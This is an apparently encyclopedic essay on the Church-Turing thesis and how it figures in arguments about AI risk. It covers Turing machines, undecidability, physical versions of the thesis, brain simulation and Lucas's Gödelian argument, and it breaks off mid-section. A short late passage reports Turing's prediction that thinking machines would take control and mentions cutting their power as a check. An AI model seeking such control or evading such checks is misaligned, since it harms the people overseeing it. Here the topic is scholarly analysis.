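# The Church-Turing thesis in arguments about AI risk

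## What the Church-Turing thesis says

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a very simple computer) can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing arrived at it independently in the mid-1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and it has been a foundation of computer science ever since.

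People cite the Church-Turing thesis on both sides of debates about artificial intelligence. Some combine it with proofs that no Turing machine can solve certain problems, and conclude that machines will never match human thought and so give little cause for worry. Others conclude that a computer could do anything a brain can, so machines as capable as people, or far more capable, are possible in principle. The two sides often have different claims in mind, because the name covers several distinct claims.

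### Effective methods and Turing machines

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output. For example, squaring pairs 4 with 16. A yes-or-no problem is also a function, whose output is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

An effective method is a way of working out a function's values by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives four conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023). The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. It yields the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, using only paper and pencil. And it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions. So does the truth-table test in logic, which determines whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the truth of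 its parts. One writes a row for every combination of true and false, then checks whether the last column is true in every row. A formula with 30 variables needs more than a billion rows, too many for anyone to finish, but the test is still an effective method because a person only has to be able to carry it out in principle.

These conditions are informal, since nobody has spelled out what counts as insight. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) replaced them with an exact model by reducing the work of a person calculating to the operations of a machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next, which may include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one square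 left or right, and changing state.

Turing's first example has four states, here labelled A to D. It starts in state A on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | print 0, move right | B |
| B | blank | move right | C |
| C | blank | print 1, move right | D |
| D | blank | move right | A |

In state A the machine prints 0, moves one square to the right and goes into state B. In B it leaves the square blank (Turing liked to keep every other square free for rough notes), moves right and goes into C. In C it prints 1, moves right and goes into D. In D it leaves another square blank, moves right and returns to A. After eight steps the tape contains 0, blank, 1, blank, 0, blank, 1, blank. The machine continues forever, producing the sequence 010101 and so on.

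This machine never uses what it has already written. Turing also gave a version that does, and it needs only one state. On a blank square it prints 0. On a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. It prints the same sequence. A machine for multiplication, or for the digits of π, has a much longer table, but its entries are of the same few kinds.

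### Universal computers

Turing next turned such tables into data. He rewrote each line of a table as a string of letters and then replaced the letters with digits, so the four-line machine above became a 47-digit number beginning 31332531. A number can be written on a tape, and Turing then described a machine that reads the description of another machine from its tape and carries out, step by step, what that other machine would have done. This is the universal Turing machine. More generally, a universal computer is a machine that can run the program of any Turing machine, given enough time and memory. The same device can therefore multiply numbers or sort names, depending on its program.

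The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that ordinary digital computers are universal until they run out of time or memory. It also warns that they cannot compute everything, contrary to a common belief. A counting argument shows why. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, because there are vastly more of them than there are whole numbers. Almost every real number therefore has a decimal expansion that no program generates. For each of these numbers, no program computes the function whose value at *n* is the *n*th digit.

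### Why logicians accept a thesis that they cannot prove

The classical thesis is that a function has an effective method if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. One direction is easy to show, because the table of a Turing machine is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with a pencil could follow without any insight. The substantial claim is the other direction, that a Turing machine can compute every function that has an effective method.

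The usual evidence for the thesis is that several people made the informal idea of an effective method exact in different ways, and their definitions proved equivalent. Church used lambda-definability, which rests on repeated substitution in formulas. Kurt Gödel used recursion, which roughly means defining a function's later values in terms of its earlier ones. Turing used machines. Emil Post, working independently, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. All of these definitions, and the serious attempts that followed, pick out the same class of functions of positive whole numbers. In addition, no one has produced an effective method that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

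The logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that such agreement could still conceal a shared mistake. A similar mistake was possible in the 1920s, when one might have hoped that the primitive recursive functions, a class Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, included everything a person can calculate by rote. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive.

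Turing gave a more direct argument, which convinced Gödel, who had earlier dismissed Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing considered what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares at a glance, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time. Only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind affect the work, and each step depends on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. A Turing machine can imitate anyone who works within these limits, by taking several small steps where the clerk takes one. For readers who might doubt that a machine's internal state could stand in for a state of mind, Turing replaced states of mind with written notes. The clerk could stop after any step, leave a note on how to continue, and later resume from the note alone.

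That argument proves that the thesis is true if Turing's description of the clerk is correct, but nobody has proved that the description is correct. Gödel later complained that Turing had overlooked how a mind develops as it is used, so that the number of relevant states might grow without limit. More recent attempts at a proof also rest on unproved assumptions. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of Church's thesis from four axioms in 2008, but anyone who doubts the thesis can also doubt that the axioms capture everything a person can calculate. Turing described such claims as "something between a theorem and a definition", a phrase that Copeland endorses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Still, the thesis is about as secure as an unproved claim can be, and very few logicians dispute it.

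### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

With an exact definition of a method, one can prove that no method solves certain problems. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Many writers attribute it to Turing, but the logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s. The proof that it is undecidable starts by assuming that some algorithm does decide it.

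1. Suppose that some program H solves the problem. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes, and it outputs "stops" if P would stop on that input and "runs on" if P would not.
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols like any other, so it can serve as an input. H must therefore work, among other cases, when the input to P is P's own text.
3. Use H to build a new program D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out whether P stops on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs on", D stops.
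4. Now run D on the text of D. If D stops, then H must have output "runs on" for this very case, and H was wrong. If D does not stop, then H must have output "stops", and H was wrong again.
5. By assumption H is never wrong, so there is no such program as H.

Anyone who had H could write D in a few lines, so the contradiction means that H cannot exist. The proof is about Turing machines, and the step from "no Turing machine solves this" to "no effective method solves this" requires the Church-Turing thesis.

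Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will never halt, because it might still stop later. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial question about which function a program computes.

Church and Turing were working on a different problem, the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"). David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for an effective method to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is provable. In 1928 they called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected a solution. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists.

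Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is a related result. A formal system is a mechanical procedure for producing formulas, which are called its provable formulas. For every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic, some statement in the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved in it. Gödel's original proof dealt with one particular system, and he credited Turing's analysis of mechanical procedures with letting him state the result in this general form.

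### The classical, physical and extended versions

The claims so far are about people calculating with pencil and paper, and machines that imitate them. Since the 1980s, writers have also used the name "Church-Turing thesis" for claims about physics and about the speed of computation.

| Version | What it claims | About what | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A function has an effective method if and only if a Turing machine can compute it | Calculation by a person who follows rules | No accepted proof, but almost universal agreement |
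| Physical | A universal computer can simulate every physical process | Everything in nature | An open question that depends on the laws of physics |
| Extended | A Turing machine can simulate every reasonable computing device without more than a polynomial loss of speed | The efficiency of computing devices | An empirical conjecture that quantum computers may refute |

The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a physical version of the thesis in 1985. Deutsch's is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and it serves as a premise in arguments that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Deutsch noticed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate classical physical systems, because their quantities vary continuously while the machine moves in discrete steps. He therefore based his version on a universal quantum computer instead. Copeland and Oron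 Shagrir prefer to require only that a Turing machine can simulate each finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

Nobody knows whether even the looser claim is true. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, argued for it in 1980. He assumed that a device's parts have a minimum size and that signals within it have a maximum speed. From these and a few other assumptions, he proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic device, even one with a great many parts working in parallel. He said clearly that the argument does not extend to continuous systems. On the other side, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave can start from computable initial conditions, obey the ordinary wave equation, and still develop in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. It is unknown whether those initial conditions ever occur in nature.

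In another result, from 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can tell, for every material in a certain class of idealised quantum materials, whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next. They did this by encoding the halting problem in the materials. The proof does not show that the materials are impossible to simulate, because a system can have undecidable properties and still be simulated. For example, a Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine step by step, but no general method can tell whether the simulated machine will stop. Cubitt also concedes that the materials are rather artificial.

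The extended version limits how much faster than a Turing machine any device can be. As the computer scientist Andrew Yao states it, if some device computes a function in time *T*, then a Turing machine can compute the function in time *T* to the power *k*, for some fixed *k*. With *k* equal to 2, a task that takes the device 1,000 steps takes the Turing machine a million, which is tolerable. The extended thesis rules out an exponential slowdown, which could turn the same 1,000 steps into 2 to the power 1,000, a number with more than 300 digits. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but seems to need time that grows too fast with the size of the problem, and the extended thesis implies that no hardware can make an intractable problem tractable. Quantum computers threaten the extended thesis because the known ways of simulating them on ordinary machines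 become hopelessly slow as the number of components grows. But a Turing machine can still simulate the standard kind of quantum computer, however slowly, so such a computer computes no function that a Turing machine cannot and does not threaten the classical thesis.

### Whether the classical thesis covers machines

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person employed to calculate, and Copeland bases his reading of the thesis on this fact. When Turing wrote that a function was uncomputable, he meant that no human computer could calculate it by an effective method. Copeland argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the case for the classical thesis has no bearing on whether some machine could produce the values of such a function. The agreement between the definitions of Church, Turing and Post is not evidence about the limits of machines in general, because all three definitions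 were attempts to capture what a person can do by rote. Copeland accuses Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, of treating the agreement as such evidence in 1980.

Hypercomputation is the hypothetical computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute. Copeland's favourite illustration is an accelerating Turing machine. Its first step takes one moment, its second half a moment, its third a quarter, and so on. These times add up to two moments, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in that time. To find out whether a given program stops, the machine writes 0 on an answer square and simulates the program, changing the 0 to 1 only if the program stops. After two moments, the square holds the answer. Copeland uses this machine to show that the thesis is false as a claim about every machine one can describe. He does not suggest that anyone could build it, and he thinks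 it is an open question whether the thesis is false of machines that obey the actual laws of physics.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, disputes both the history and the illustration. (A supertask is an infinite series of steps completed in a finite time.) On the history, he cites the opening paragraph of the 1936 paper, where Turing calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal, and a 1947 lecture in which Turing treated "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" as the same thing. The lecture is weak evidence because, as Copeland notes, Turing had explained earlier in it that by a machine process he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out. Turing's claim in the lecture is therefore about Turing machines, and it restates the classical thesis.

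Müller has a more interesting argument against accelerating machines. In it, such a machine calculates the digits of π and writes each new digit over the previous one, on a square that nothing else can alter. Once the two moments are up, the square would have to show the last digit of π, but π has no last digit. One could reply that the machine's description doesn't settle what is on the square after the series ends. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made that point in 1962 about an imaginary lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often. But if the calculation determines nothing about the final state, the machine has no output and so has not computed anything.

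The dilemma is a serious problem for the π machine. It has less force against Copeland's own example, where the answer square changes at most once, and Müller grants that neither possible answer leads to a contradiction there. He objects instead that an unchanged 0 would have to be the effect of infinitely many steps, and that he can find no principle that excludes the contradictory machines but allows this one. These objections shift the burden of proof onto the defenders of hypercomputation but do not refute them.

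The disagreement matters less for arguments about AI than one might expect, because neither Müller nor Copeland takes the thesis to guarantee that a computer can simulate any physical system. Müller defends the thesis only for digital algorithms, and he accepts that there is good reason to think analogue mechanisms could compute functions that no Turing machine can.

### How the versions get mixed up

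Careful people switch from one version of the thesis to another. One example is *Church-Turing thesis* (Sevilla Molina and Rogstad, 2016), a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. It begins with the classical statement that every effectively computable function is Turing-computable. It then restates this as a claim about every function that "can be computed by physical means", and adds in a footnote that this excludes hypercomputers. The restatement is much stronger, and whether it is true depends on physics. Yet the evidence the page then offers is the equivalence between Turing's machines and Church's lambda calculus, which supports only the classical statement. A reader could easily conclude that the claim about all physical computation is as well established as the claim about pencil and paper.

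In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends the thesis in a different way, claiming that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot solve. Church and Turing made a claim only about what people can do by following instructions without insight. Someone who fully accepts their claim can still hold that people sometimes reach answers in other ways.

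### Finite problems, and the cases that occur

People who argue from undecidability to the limits of machines often pass over two features of the concept.

Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. If the number of cases is finite, there is a table that lists the right answer to each, and a program that looks up answers in this table solves the problem. An example is the halting problem restricted to programs and inputs of at most 1,000 characters each. Every such program either stops on a given input or does not, so the correct table exists and the restricted problem is computable. But nobody knows how to fill in the table, and the observable universe does not contain enough matter to write it on. A problem is computable if a suitable program exists, even if nobody can find that program or run it. Someone who wants to show that a finite task is out of reach for machines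 therefore has to argue from size, time or ignorance rather than from undecidability.

It is easy to trip over this. Müller discusses whether the string 777 occurs anywhere in the digits of π, and he calls this a problem that a Turing machine cannot compute, on the grounds that a search which found nothing would never end. That is true of the search. The question itself has a single case, and of two very short programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", one is bound to be correct. (It is the first: the string does occur.)

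The other feature is that an undecidable problem may be manageable in the cases people meet in practice. The proof rules out a single method that gives the right answer in every case. Before 1936, Hilbert already knew of effective methods for two fragments of the logic in the Entscheidungsproblem. Leopold Löwenheim had dealt with one of them in 1915, and Frank Ramsey solved further special cases before his death in 1930. All of those methods still work. Programmers also routinely prove that particular programs stop. No theorem rules out a checker that outputs "stops", "runs on" or "don't know" and is never wrong when it gives one of the first two answers.

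Any method for the halting problem that always finishes must fail in infinitely many cases, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. If it failed in only finitely many, one could list the right answers to those cases in a table, attach the table to the method, and have a complete solution, which the proof shows to be impossible. The theorem does not determine whether the failures include programs that matter a great deal or only programs that nobody would ever write. To settle that, one has to look at where the programs come from.

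## From computable physics to the possibility of machine intelligence

People who cite computability as a reason to take machine intelligence seriously usually argue from the brain:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. A simulation that reproduces the brain's behaviour has the brain's abilities.
4. So a computer could have every intellectual ability that people have.

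The conclusion is that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks) is possible. Nothing follows yet about danger. For that, one needs at least three more premises:

5. Someone will build such a machine.
6. Machines of this kind can come to exceed us.
7. Their aims, or the uses people find for them, will do serious harm.

Turing gave an early version of the first four steps in a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). He pointed out that a digital computer can replace any other calculating machine, because it can be programmed to work out what that machine would print and then print the same thing. If brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. The argument requires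 the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules this out. It also requires a computer with enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the first electronic computers.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a related argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be human-level AI. He concluded that there will be human-level AI before long unless something prevents it. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal workings detailed enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour, and by "before long" he means within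 centuries. His argument needs no principle about every physical system, since it concerns only the brain, but unlike the four steps above, it needs a forecast about technology.

### What Wolfram and Deutsch claimed in 1985

The second premise is a form of the physical Church-Turing thesis. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) expected universal computers to be as powerful as any system that can physically exist, and so able to simulate any physical system. According to Wolfram, this holds if every physical system has a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate, in a space with finitely many dimensions. He did not prove that nature meets these conditions.

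Wolfram was mainly interested in what he called computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without tracing every moment in between. Wolfram argued that many systems have no such shortcut, and that the only way to learn what they will do is to simulate each step or to wait and watch. If the brain is irreducible in this sense, a computer could still simulate it, but nobody could predict its behavior much faster than by running the simulation.

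In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) stated a stricter principle and proved part of it. The principle is that a universal computing machine that works "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that one could make or experiment on. A machine works by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be written in finite form. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the system it simulates, even statistically.

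Deutsch's proof covers systems with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means systems that a finite list of numbers can describe completely. The proof has to show that a computer with a limited stock of basic operations can match such a system exactly, even though the system can change in a continuous range of ways. Deutsch used the third law of thermodynamics, which implies that nobody can isolate a real system completely from its surroundings, so its behaviour always includes some noise. In the space of all possible behaviours, the noiseless ones lie on the boundary and the real ones lie inside. A universal quantum computer can produce behaviours arbitrarily close to any given one, and it can also choose among several at random, with any probabilities. A random mixture of behaviours that surround the target can equal the target exactly, much as weights on the corners of a triangle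 can balance it at any point inside.

Deutsch said that whether everything in nature has a state space of this kind "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He did offer some evidence that it does. If the accepted theory of black holes is right, a region enclosed by a surface of area *A* has at most *e* to the power *Ac*³/4ħ*G* distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a surface of a tenth of a square metre, about enough to enclose a brain, the formula gives a number with more than 10 to the power 67 digits. The proof requires only that this number be finite, but its size suggests that we can infer little from finiteness about what anyone could build.

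Researchers still use the physical Church-Turing thesis as an assumption. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, for example, Wolpert (2024) relies on it to connect computer science with physics when he asks whether our universe could be a simulation.

### Deutsch's claim that AGI must be possible

By 2012 Deutsch had turned the principle into an argument about minds. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can emulate it.

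This claim sounds more confident than the 1985 paper's, but it is weaker. The paper required perfect simulation of everything in nature, while the essay requires only arbitrarily good approximation and relies on the known laws of physics. The gaps in those laws concern extreme conditions such as the interior of a black hole. A brain operates at ordinary temperatures and energies, where physicists have tested their theories very thoroughly, so an unknown law that affected it would have to be unusually well hidden.

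If an approximation is enough, an ordinary computer could in principle simulate a brain as well as a quantum computer could. The mathematical physicist John Baez discusses this in a comment on Elwes's blog post *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*. Baez grants that no Turing machine could simulate a brain exactly, since physics describes the brain's state with continuous quantities. But he reports having shown as an undergraduate that the quantum equation for charged point particles is computable, in the sense that a Turing machine can approximate how the particles evolve. He adds that nobody is anywhere near simulating a brain particle by particle. In practice one would need a vastly coarser model and have to hope that it acted enough like a brain. Neuroscience, rather than any principle of physics, would have to determine how coarse the model could be.

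### The Church-Turing fallacy

The second premise does not follow from the classical thesis alone, though many writers have tried to derive it that way. It would be far more secure if it did. The classical thesis is about rote calculation, so applying it to the brain would require first showing that neurons calculate in that sense.

Copeland calls this mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. The philosopher Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, describes it as the inference from the classical thesis, plus the assumption that the mind is a mechanism, to the conclusion that the mind works by computation. A weaker version, which is the shortcut to the second premise, is to infer only that a Turing machine could simulate the mind. Piccinini finds perhaps the earliest case in John von Neumann, who argued in 1951 that a finite neural network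 can carry out anything one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Patricia and Paul Churchland wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program, and enough memory and time, can compute any "rule-governed" function. On a natural reading of that phrase, the halting problem is a counterexample, because a definite rule fixes its answers but no Turing machine can compute them all.

The mistake is easy to make. In a blog post called *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding the fallacy in the entry on artificial intelligence he had written for a 2006 encyclopedia.

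Elwes, a mathematician, gives the popular version of the argument. He takes the thesis to cover processes that are computable by any means, and supports it by noting that cellular automata, neural networks and even quantum computers can compute only what a Turing machine can. This is decent evidence about devices people have designed for computing, but nobody designed the brain, and whether it computes is part of the dispute. Elwes recognises three ways to deny that the mind is computable: it might need some extra metaphysical ingredient, it might be a hypercomputer, or it might depend essentially on randomness. He considers each less likely than the mind being computable.

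Piccinini also raises the possibility that the brain is a mechanism that does not compute at all. On most views, a storm does not compute either, yet meteorologists simulate storms on computers because they have equations for the air and numerical methods for solving them approximately. The second premise could likewise be true of the brain even if the brain is not a computer. Piccinini treats approximation as unrelated to the classical thesis. The argument from the brain requires good enough equations, or some other workable model, rather than a theory on which thinking is computation, and the evidence for those has to come from physics and neuroscience.

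Turing did not commit the Church-Turing fallacy. In his radio talk, he treated it as an assumption that the brain's behavior can be predicted by calculation, and he reported an eminent physicist's reason for rejecting that assumption.

### Whether the brain could do what no computer can

If the brain were a hypercomputer, and human abilities depended on this, the second premise would be false of the brain, the system the argument is about. In 2007, Piccinini found little, if any, evidence that people could build and use a hypercomputer. The proposed designs rely on exotic resources. Some require a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a warped universe in which an observer could receive the result of an endless calculation after a finite wait. Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons, which occupy a small region of ordinary space, have access to anything like it. Another proposal, by Hava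 Siegelmann, uses quantities whose values matter to infinitely many decimal places, but the noise in neurons would swamp all but the first few.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain exploits non-computable physics, which nobody has yet discovered. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch rejects this, along with the milder idea that the brain is a quantum computer. He reports that most researchers in the quantum theory of computation agree with him that neither is a plausible source of the brain's unique abilities, though their agreement is not proof. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, that would not undermine the argument, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith challenge the second premise on different grounds, arguing that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as the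 brain.

Randomness causes less trouble than Elwes's list suggests. Piccinini is right that a truly random process refutes the strictest physical thesis, on which everything physical systems do is Turing-computable, because no Turing machine generates true randomness. But a source of randomness can be attached to the computer, and Turing proposed using a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Deutsch confirms that a Turing machine with a random number generator could come arbitrarily close to imitating any finite random process that moves in discrete steps. Small errors might also grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the simulated brain diverged from the original. The simulation would then fail to predict what a particular person will say, but it could still produce the sort of thing a person might say, which is all the third premise requires.

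Even if some process in the brain is uncomputable, imitating a person is a finite task, because a person lives for a limited time and can distinguish only finitely many sights and sounds. A lookup table of suitable responses could do it, though nobody could ever build one that large. Hypercomputation in the brain would therefore make imitating a person take enormous resources, but the task would still be computable.

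The same table is a reason not to rely heavily on "possible in principle" in step 4. A machine that needs more memory than there are atoms in the universe can't be built, so it poses no threat. Human brains are better evidence that human-level intelligence is practicable. Each one fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of nature don't require an impossibly large machine for that level of intelligence.

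### Simulating a mind and having one

The philosopher John Searle disputes the third premise in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would find faultless. Like Turing's clerk, he gets the right answers without insight, and he still understands no Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands no Chinese either. He argues more broadly that simulating a process is different from having it, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

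Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the answers are faultless. If he is right, a simulated brain might understand and feel nothing, but it would still answer every question as well as the original. His argument therefore doesn't contradict the third premise, which is about abilities.

Whether a simulation amounts to the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A simulated calculator really does add, even though simulated rain is not wet. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport 2022) gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach, which really does write music, whether good or bad. Much mental work is like this. A computer can produce a valid proof or a workable plan for a bank fraud whether or not anything in the computer understands it.

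Searle thought his objection did bear on danger. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers will not set out to destroy us because they have no beliefs, desires or motives. He may be right in his sense of the words. But a chess program does not want to win in that sense, and it still beats nearly everyone because it reliably picks moves that lead to checkmate. A machine that just as reliably picked actions leading to some harmful result would be dangerous even if it wanted nothing. Whether it was conscious would greatly affect our moral obligations to it, but would have little effect on the harm it could do.

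Searle has also likened the idea that the mind is a computer program to older comparisons of the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch replies that the idea is not a metaphor, because universality follows from the known laws of physics. But this reply proves too much, since universality also implies that a computer could emulate a thunderstorm, and nobody infers that a storm is essentially a program. As Piccinini observes, a principle that applies to every physical object cannot explain what is special about minds. Deutsch does not need to claim that the mind is a program to conclude that AGI is possible, because the third premise requires only the right behaviour.

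### Machines of another design

A machine could reach human abilities without simulating a brain. Aircraft fly without flapping, so an engineer's failure to copy a bird's wing would be little evidence that flight was impossible. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment about visitors from space who impress us with their mathematics and poetry, and who turn out to contain only a seething mixture of gases. It would be odd to deny that they think just because they have no neurons. Rapaport concludes only that nobody currently knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI could not match human intelligence.

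Simulation is therefore a fallback in the argument. It is one route to human-level machines that seems possible in principle, and ruling it out would not rule out the others. Chalmers makes a second argument of this type, from evolution. An unthinking process of variation and selection produced human intelligence, so people who can think ahead should be able to produce it too. Turing also expected an approach other than copying the brain, and believed that programming a machine to think would closely resemble teaching.

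Deutsch argues that the missing piece may be small, perhaps a single idea. In his view, people have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. That inference is shaky, because those differences take effect in an animal that already has eyes, memory and a large brain. A programmer who starts without these may need much more information than those differences contain.

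### From possible to dangerous

Universality does not support any of the remaining premises. The fifth, for example, is that someone will build the machine. Turing compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but has too little paper and would not know what to write if he had more. In this analogy, universality guarantees only that paper and ink could record the treatise. Research, money and politics determine whether anyone finds the right program, can afford to run it and chooses to do so.

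Brain simulation gives little support to the sixth premise, that machines can exceed us. Chalmers notes that improving an emulation of a human brain makes it more accurate but, past a certain point, no more intelligent. Running emulated people on faster hardware, or in large numbers, might speed up the search for something more intelligent, and programmers might find ways to improve the emulations. How far this would go is an empirical question, and Deutsch denies that any machine could understand a wider range of things than people can.

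As for the seventh, a universal computer runs harmful and harmless programs equally well. We can't predict from a machine's universality which program people will give it, or what a machine that learns will end up doing.

Deutsch is fully convinced of the first four steps, yet they do not alarm him. He argues that an AGI would be a person, and that one exceptionally creative person who turns to evil can already do enormous harm. In his view, the struggle between good and evil ideas is as old as our species and does not depend on the hardware. He also thinks that programming AGIs so that they could never harm us would amount to slavery and would remove the creativity that made them intelligent. But he points out in the same essay that anyone could easily copy an AGI, and that a rogue programmer might create billions. Societies have survived the occasional gifted villain partly because such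 people are rare and mortal. An AGI's hardware would make it possible to create a billion copies of one, which would be a new kind of problem.

Turing accepted much the same four steps as Deutsch, and he worried that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than its makers, "and then where should we be?", as he asked his radio audience. People might keep such machines under control by cutting the power now and then, but he thought the experience would still humble our species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, but people don't worry about it because we have lived with these animals for so long without their getting much more intelligent. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would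 almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), another talk from about the same time, for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He predicted that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, neither of which follows from universality.

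## The argument that human minds exceed every algorithm

Some people reject the argument from the brain because they think Gödel's incompleteness theorem refutes it. If they are right, no program has all the abilities of a human mathematician, however fast the computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that it would then be impossible, even in principle, to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people.

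### Lucas's argument

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, gave the argument its best-known form:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. The assumptions built into the machine are the system's axioms, its types of operation are the rules of inference, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence that it cannot produce as true.
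3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot. Since this holds for any machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The sentence in step 2 amounts to "This sentence is not provable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. The system could also refute it by checking the proof, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

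An engineer can add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences forever is incomplete. Randomness doesn't help either, because a machine that selects randomly among valid steps still produces only theorems of the same system. If it can also select invalid steps, it can produce contradictions.

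Turing had considered this type of argument in 1950. He replied that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has won only a "petty triumph", because another machine could answer it, and people give plenty of wrong answers themselves. Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. He compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, moves first and must name a particular machine as the model of a mind. Lucas then points to something this machine can't do. The mechanist may choose a different machine, but then Lucas gets another turn.

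This is a good answer to Turing's point about other machines. If a mind is a machine, it is one particular machine, so it doesn't matter that no single question defeats every machine. But Lucas can give this answer only if he knows that the sentence is true.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

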